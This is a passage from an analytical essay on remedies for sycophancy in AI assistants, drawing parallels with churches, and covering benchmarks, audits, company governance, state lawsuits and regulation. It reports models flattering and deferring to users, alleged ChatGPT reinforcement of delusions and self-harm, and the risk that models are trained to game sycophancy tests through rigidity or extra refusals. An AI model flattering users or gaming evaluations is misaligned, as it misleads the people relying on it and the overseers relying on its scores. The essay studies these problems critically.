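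Claude's low score in conversation fits the idea that business customers reward candour. But the model from Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, scored second lowest in conversation and lowest of the six on tasks. The companies differ in so many other ways that these scores can't isolate the effect of how each one makes money. All the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey leaned toward the user, and they came from companies with very different businesses, so none of those business models has eliminated the problem.

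The scores for tasks matter particularly to business buyers, whose staff mostly give assistants tasks. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who writes that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report in favour of discharge. A model that would dispute the doctor's reading in conversation may write the report without objecting. Every model was more deferential when given a task, even though the researchers kept only prompts where an accurate answer clearly mattered.

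### Paying for an assistant without selling it

A government or a charity could fund an assistant that doesn't need to win customers. Hume wanted to pay the clergy fixed salaries for a similar reason, and in Eswaran's model a subsidy can improve a struggling church's message. As with churches, the funder would have to pay a fixed amount, because a grant per user would restore the incentive to please.

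But a developer that doesn't depend on customers won't necessarily make a candid model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3, made by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, repeated users' opinions in more than 80 percent of cases. Training examples can cause this behaviour even when a developer has no subscribers to lose.

A ministry that pays for an assistant might want it to give comforting answers about the ministry. Botas and colleagues found that models from Chinese and Western developers expressed different degrees of support for politically sensitive claims. This suggests that a developer's political surroundings can affect what its models say, though it doesn't prove that any government dictated an answer. A public assistant would need protection from its funder as well as from its audience, such as a budget fixed for several years and a board that ministers can't dismiss.

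### Commitments that cost users

A company can also decide to be candid and accept losing some users. Many American churches seem to have done something like this, and by Corbi and Sanches's original estimates, they lost many members as a result.

Anthropic's constitution, which it uses to train Claude, instructs the model not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it more than is good for them. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise instructs its models to help users instead of flattering them. Yet OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite having such a rule.

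In Corbi and Sanches's model of the clergy, a church moves further from its convictions when each member is worth more to it, which suggests why a commitment may weaken as a company grows. If a company's revenue per user doubles and nothing else changes, it will drift twice as far unless its convictions become twice as strong. A principle that costs a company little revenue when it has a million users may cost it a great deal when it has a billion.

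Anthropic's governance could help such a commitment last. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. If Claude lost users because it was too candid, directors chosen this way might be more willing to support the managers responsible than directors who answered only to investors. Smith's contrast between pastors who depended on parish elections and Scottish ministers with secure incomes is a loose parallel.

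The Trust's trustees choose directors but don't review individual answers. They can defend candour only if somebody measures it and tells them when it declines. The arrangement also has to survive pressure from people who would profit from changing it. So far it is only a plausible safeguard, because there is no public example of the Trust protecting candour at the cost of revenue.

A group of 42 state attorneys general (December 2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to separate safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue, to name the executives responsible for these outputs, and to judge staff and leaders partly by safety results. Such rules would affect the people who decide whether to release a model. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of users has a personal reason to overlook flattery, whatever the company's principles.

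Conviction can also preserve error. A preacher who never changes his sermon to please his listeners may be wrong every week, and losing members won't correct him if he takes it as proof of his integrity. An AI company could become just as attached to a mistaken view of medicine or politics, and it would repeat the mistake to far more people. Candour should therefore mean following the evidence rather than holding a particular position. The company should not change an answer just because a user dislikes it, but should change it when she gives a good reason. The example of the churches is of limited help here, because Corbi and Sanches measured how firmly churches kept their positions, not whether the positions were right.

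### Outside audits and published scores

The attorneys general also asked for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They wanted companies to let academics and civil society groups test models before release, without retaliation, and publish the findings without company approval. They also asked companies to publish their own test results before each release and keep a public log of incidents. These measures would make flattery less of an advantage by letting buyers see it before they choose an assistant.

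Religious markets offer little guidance on audits because nobody can inspect a promise of salvation. In Hume's account of indulgences, supervision within the church failed because the pope needed the money they raised. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI company would have a similar conflict of interest, since it would depend on the company for business. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditors and charging all the companies a fee to fund the audits.

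Outsiders can already do some of this work. Botas and colleagues test models through the interface that developers use, without access to the models' inner workings, and publish a leaderboard that they can update as new models appear. Their ranking is fairly robust. When they scored only 200 of the 349 claims, balanced across subjects, all 138 statistically clear differences between pairs of models' scores in conversation kept their direction. An auditor could therefore keep a fresh set of claims secret and still get a reliable ranking.

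The size of the scores is much less reliable. With GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge, every model's score on tasks would have been 6 to 34 points higher than with Gemini 3 Flash as the only judge. The effect of a law banning models that score above 20 would therefore depend heavily on which judge the regulator used. It would be safer to publish a ranking, or to require new models to score no worse than their predecessors on the same test.

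There is also no agreement on what to measure. The Pander Score covers support for factual claims and leaves out praise, emotional validation and moral approval, so a company could do well on it even if its assistant flattered every user. Cheng and Reshidi report that Raphaël Raux, Sinan Aral and colleagues (2026) have compared leading models on both the substance and the tone of their answers, which would make such flattery easier to see. But Aral's research group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also thinks the usual verdict that sycophancy is harmful may be incomplete, and if some sycophancy does good, the lowest score isn't necessarily the best.

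Once a score affects sales, companies will train for it. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on their test by holding rigid beliefs, because the test never gives it new evidence that should change its mind. A model could also do better on tasks by refusing more of them. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns about the same rigidity, and its subtitle calls for methods that preserve a model's ability to update.

 

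Sinha's *SycoBench-600* reduces this risk by testing both whether a model gives in to expressions of doubt, claims of authority or suggested wrong answers, and whether it accepts correct suggestions. A stubborn model would fail the second part. An auditor could also count refusals, so that a company couldn't improve its score by making its assistant less useful.

### Checking the answers people expect

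Users can change a company's incentives by checking the answers they expect as often as the ones that surprise them. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, flattery benefits the company because answers close to users' own views go unchecked. Checking both kinds equally often removes that advantage.

In the earlier example, with a real precision of 0.3 and an advertised precision of 0.97, the assistant shifted most of its estimates toward the user's view. If she checked a quarter of all answers at random, it would never do this and would instead exaggerate the difference between her view and its honest estimate, multiplying it by about 1.19.

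For the inventor who expects to sell 1,000 tools when the evidence points to 200, an honest estimate at this precision is 760.

| How often she checks, regardless of the answer | Factor | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.80 | 568 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.19 | 714 |
| Always | 1.06 | 745 |

Randomly checking a quarter of the answers removes most of the exaggeration, and checking all of them adds little. Cheng and Reshidi stress that "no way of checking makes the model honest". Still, a prediction of 714 would mislead her much less than one of 568.

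People have understandable reasons not to check answers at random. An employee whose boss blames her only when she departs from the usual practice will look hardest at advice to change something. An outside auditor doesn't face that pressure and can sample answers at random, including those that agree with the user. To affect the AI company's incentives, the auditor would have to publish the results by topic, so that users could compare them with what the company advertises. The theory also implies that companies would have less reason to distort answers if they advertised their models' reliability on law, business or health separately, instead of relying on a spectacular result in mathematics. Nobody has tested these predictions on real users.

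### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The December 2025 letter was a request and created no new law. *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025) describes it as a demand for stronger safeguards, and *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) notes that the group was bipartisan. The attorneys general listed 16 changes and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Besides audits and separate decisions on safety, the changes included permanent on-screen warnings, notices to users who had received harmful outputs, and recalls of products that a company couldn't make safe.

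The attorneys general argued that existing laws might already apply. States require companies to warn users of risks, and they prohibit defective products and unfair or deceptive practices. Some also have rules for children. Maryland bars companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests, and Vermont imposes a duty of care. The letter's definitions are weak. It calls any output "delusional" if it is false or likely to mislead, which would include a simple error about a train timetable.

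States then moved from requests to investigations and lawsuits. Kentucky's case against the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. PPC Land reports that the complaint describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o.

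Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that it covered advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy. The subpoenaed records could show whether seeking revenue made ChatGPT more flattering, which outside tests can't establish. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

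On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI.

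*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack. The company pointed to parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any safer.

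These are allegations, and the courts have had less than two months to consider them. But such cases can change a company's behaviour before a verdict. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a trial over social media addiction by paying $18 billion and adding protections for children to Facebook and Instagram. A penalty of that size could outweigh the profit from keeping users engaged. Still, lawsuits work best against severe harm that someone can trace to a conversation. If the inventor loses her savings after an encouraging answer, she will probably have no case, and no attorney general will hear about it.

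### Laws on companions and manipulation

Laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with the risk of suicide and deception about what the chatbot is. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. It also adds protections for minors, including a reminder to take a break at least every three hours.

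These laws interrupt long conversations but don't restrict agreement or praise. An assistant could remind the inventor that it is a machine and then tell her that her tool can't fail. Disclosure alone may have little effect. Church members know that a preacher depends on their donations, and many trust him anyway. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, disclosure didn't reduce the influence of the replies either.

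The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating what an assistant says. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban also covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

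A company that deliberately trained a chatbot to frighten lonely people out of leaving might break this rule, but ordinary flattery probably wouldn't. The inventor could show that the answer influenced her and that she lost money, but she would also have to show that praise was a manipulative or deceptive technique. Even though the rule covers effects as well as aims, a regulator would find this difficult to show if the flattery came from thousands of raters' preferences and nobody at the company had planned it.

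### Free speech and paternalism

In the United States, a law against flattering answers could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. To enforce it, officials would have to decide how much praise a poem deserves or whether a political opinion needs correcting. A government could use that power to punish answers it disliked.

This objection is strong against rules about particular answers, but weaker against rules about how companies design, test and describe their products. American law makes a similar distinction for religion. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a jury in a fraud case could not decide whether religious claims were true, but left room to ask whether the defendants sincerely believed them. Likewise, a court could ask whether a company hid test results showing that its product flattered users, without judging the answers themselves.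 Courts also have not settled how far the constitution protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

The charge of paternalism applies to companies as well as governments. Adults may buy horoscopes and join churches that promise prosperity, so it seems odd to forbid them an encouraging chatbot. Anderson and colleagues accept part of this objection and warn that people may resist heavy-handed guidance. That is one reason to keep their coach optional.

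Another reply is that people's wishes conflict. Knox and colleagues use the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. An assistant that serves only the immediate wish doesn't fully respect the smoker's choices. The inventor may enjoy praise and still want to know the odds before she resigns. A company could ask her in advance how frank she wants its assistant's answers to be, and keep to her choice even when she dislikes the result.

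Letting users choose their assistant doesn't solve every case. Children aren't in a position to make that choice, and a person with a delusion may choose the assistant that reinforces it. Flattery can also harm people who never chose it, such as a user's sister who doesn't get an apology because the assistant took the user's side. Stronger rules are easier to justify in these cases than when an adult asks for praise of her poem.

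### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions instead of advertising | The incentives favour it, but Meta's model scored low despite the company's reliance on advertising | The company still fears cancellations |
| Business buyers | Claude had the lowest conversational score of the leading models tested by Botas and colleagues | Buyers' and users' interests can differ, and models defer more when given tasks |
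| Public or endowed provision | Subsidies can help in Eswaran's model of churches, but a non-profit's OLMo 3 was still sycophantic | The funder may want comforting answers of its own |
| Company commitments and independent boards | Many churches kept their positions and lost members, while OpenAI broke its own rule in 2025 | Companies can revise commitments, and conviction can preserve error |
| Audits and published scores | Rankings in the Pander Score hold up when the claims or judges change | Measures differ, and companies can train to the test |
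| Checking expected answers as often as surprising ones | Theory by Cheng and Reshidi, without data from users | It replaces flattery with some exaggeration |
| State lawsuits | Meta's settlement shows that they can be costly, but the cases against OpenAI are new | They reach severe harm, usually after it has happened |
| Laws on companions and manipulation | Rules are in force in New York, California and the European Union | They leave most everyday flattery alone |
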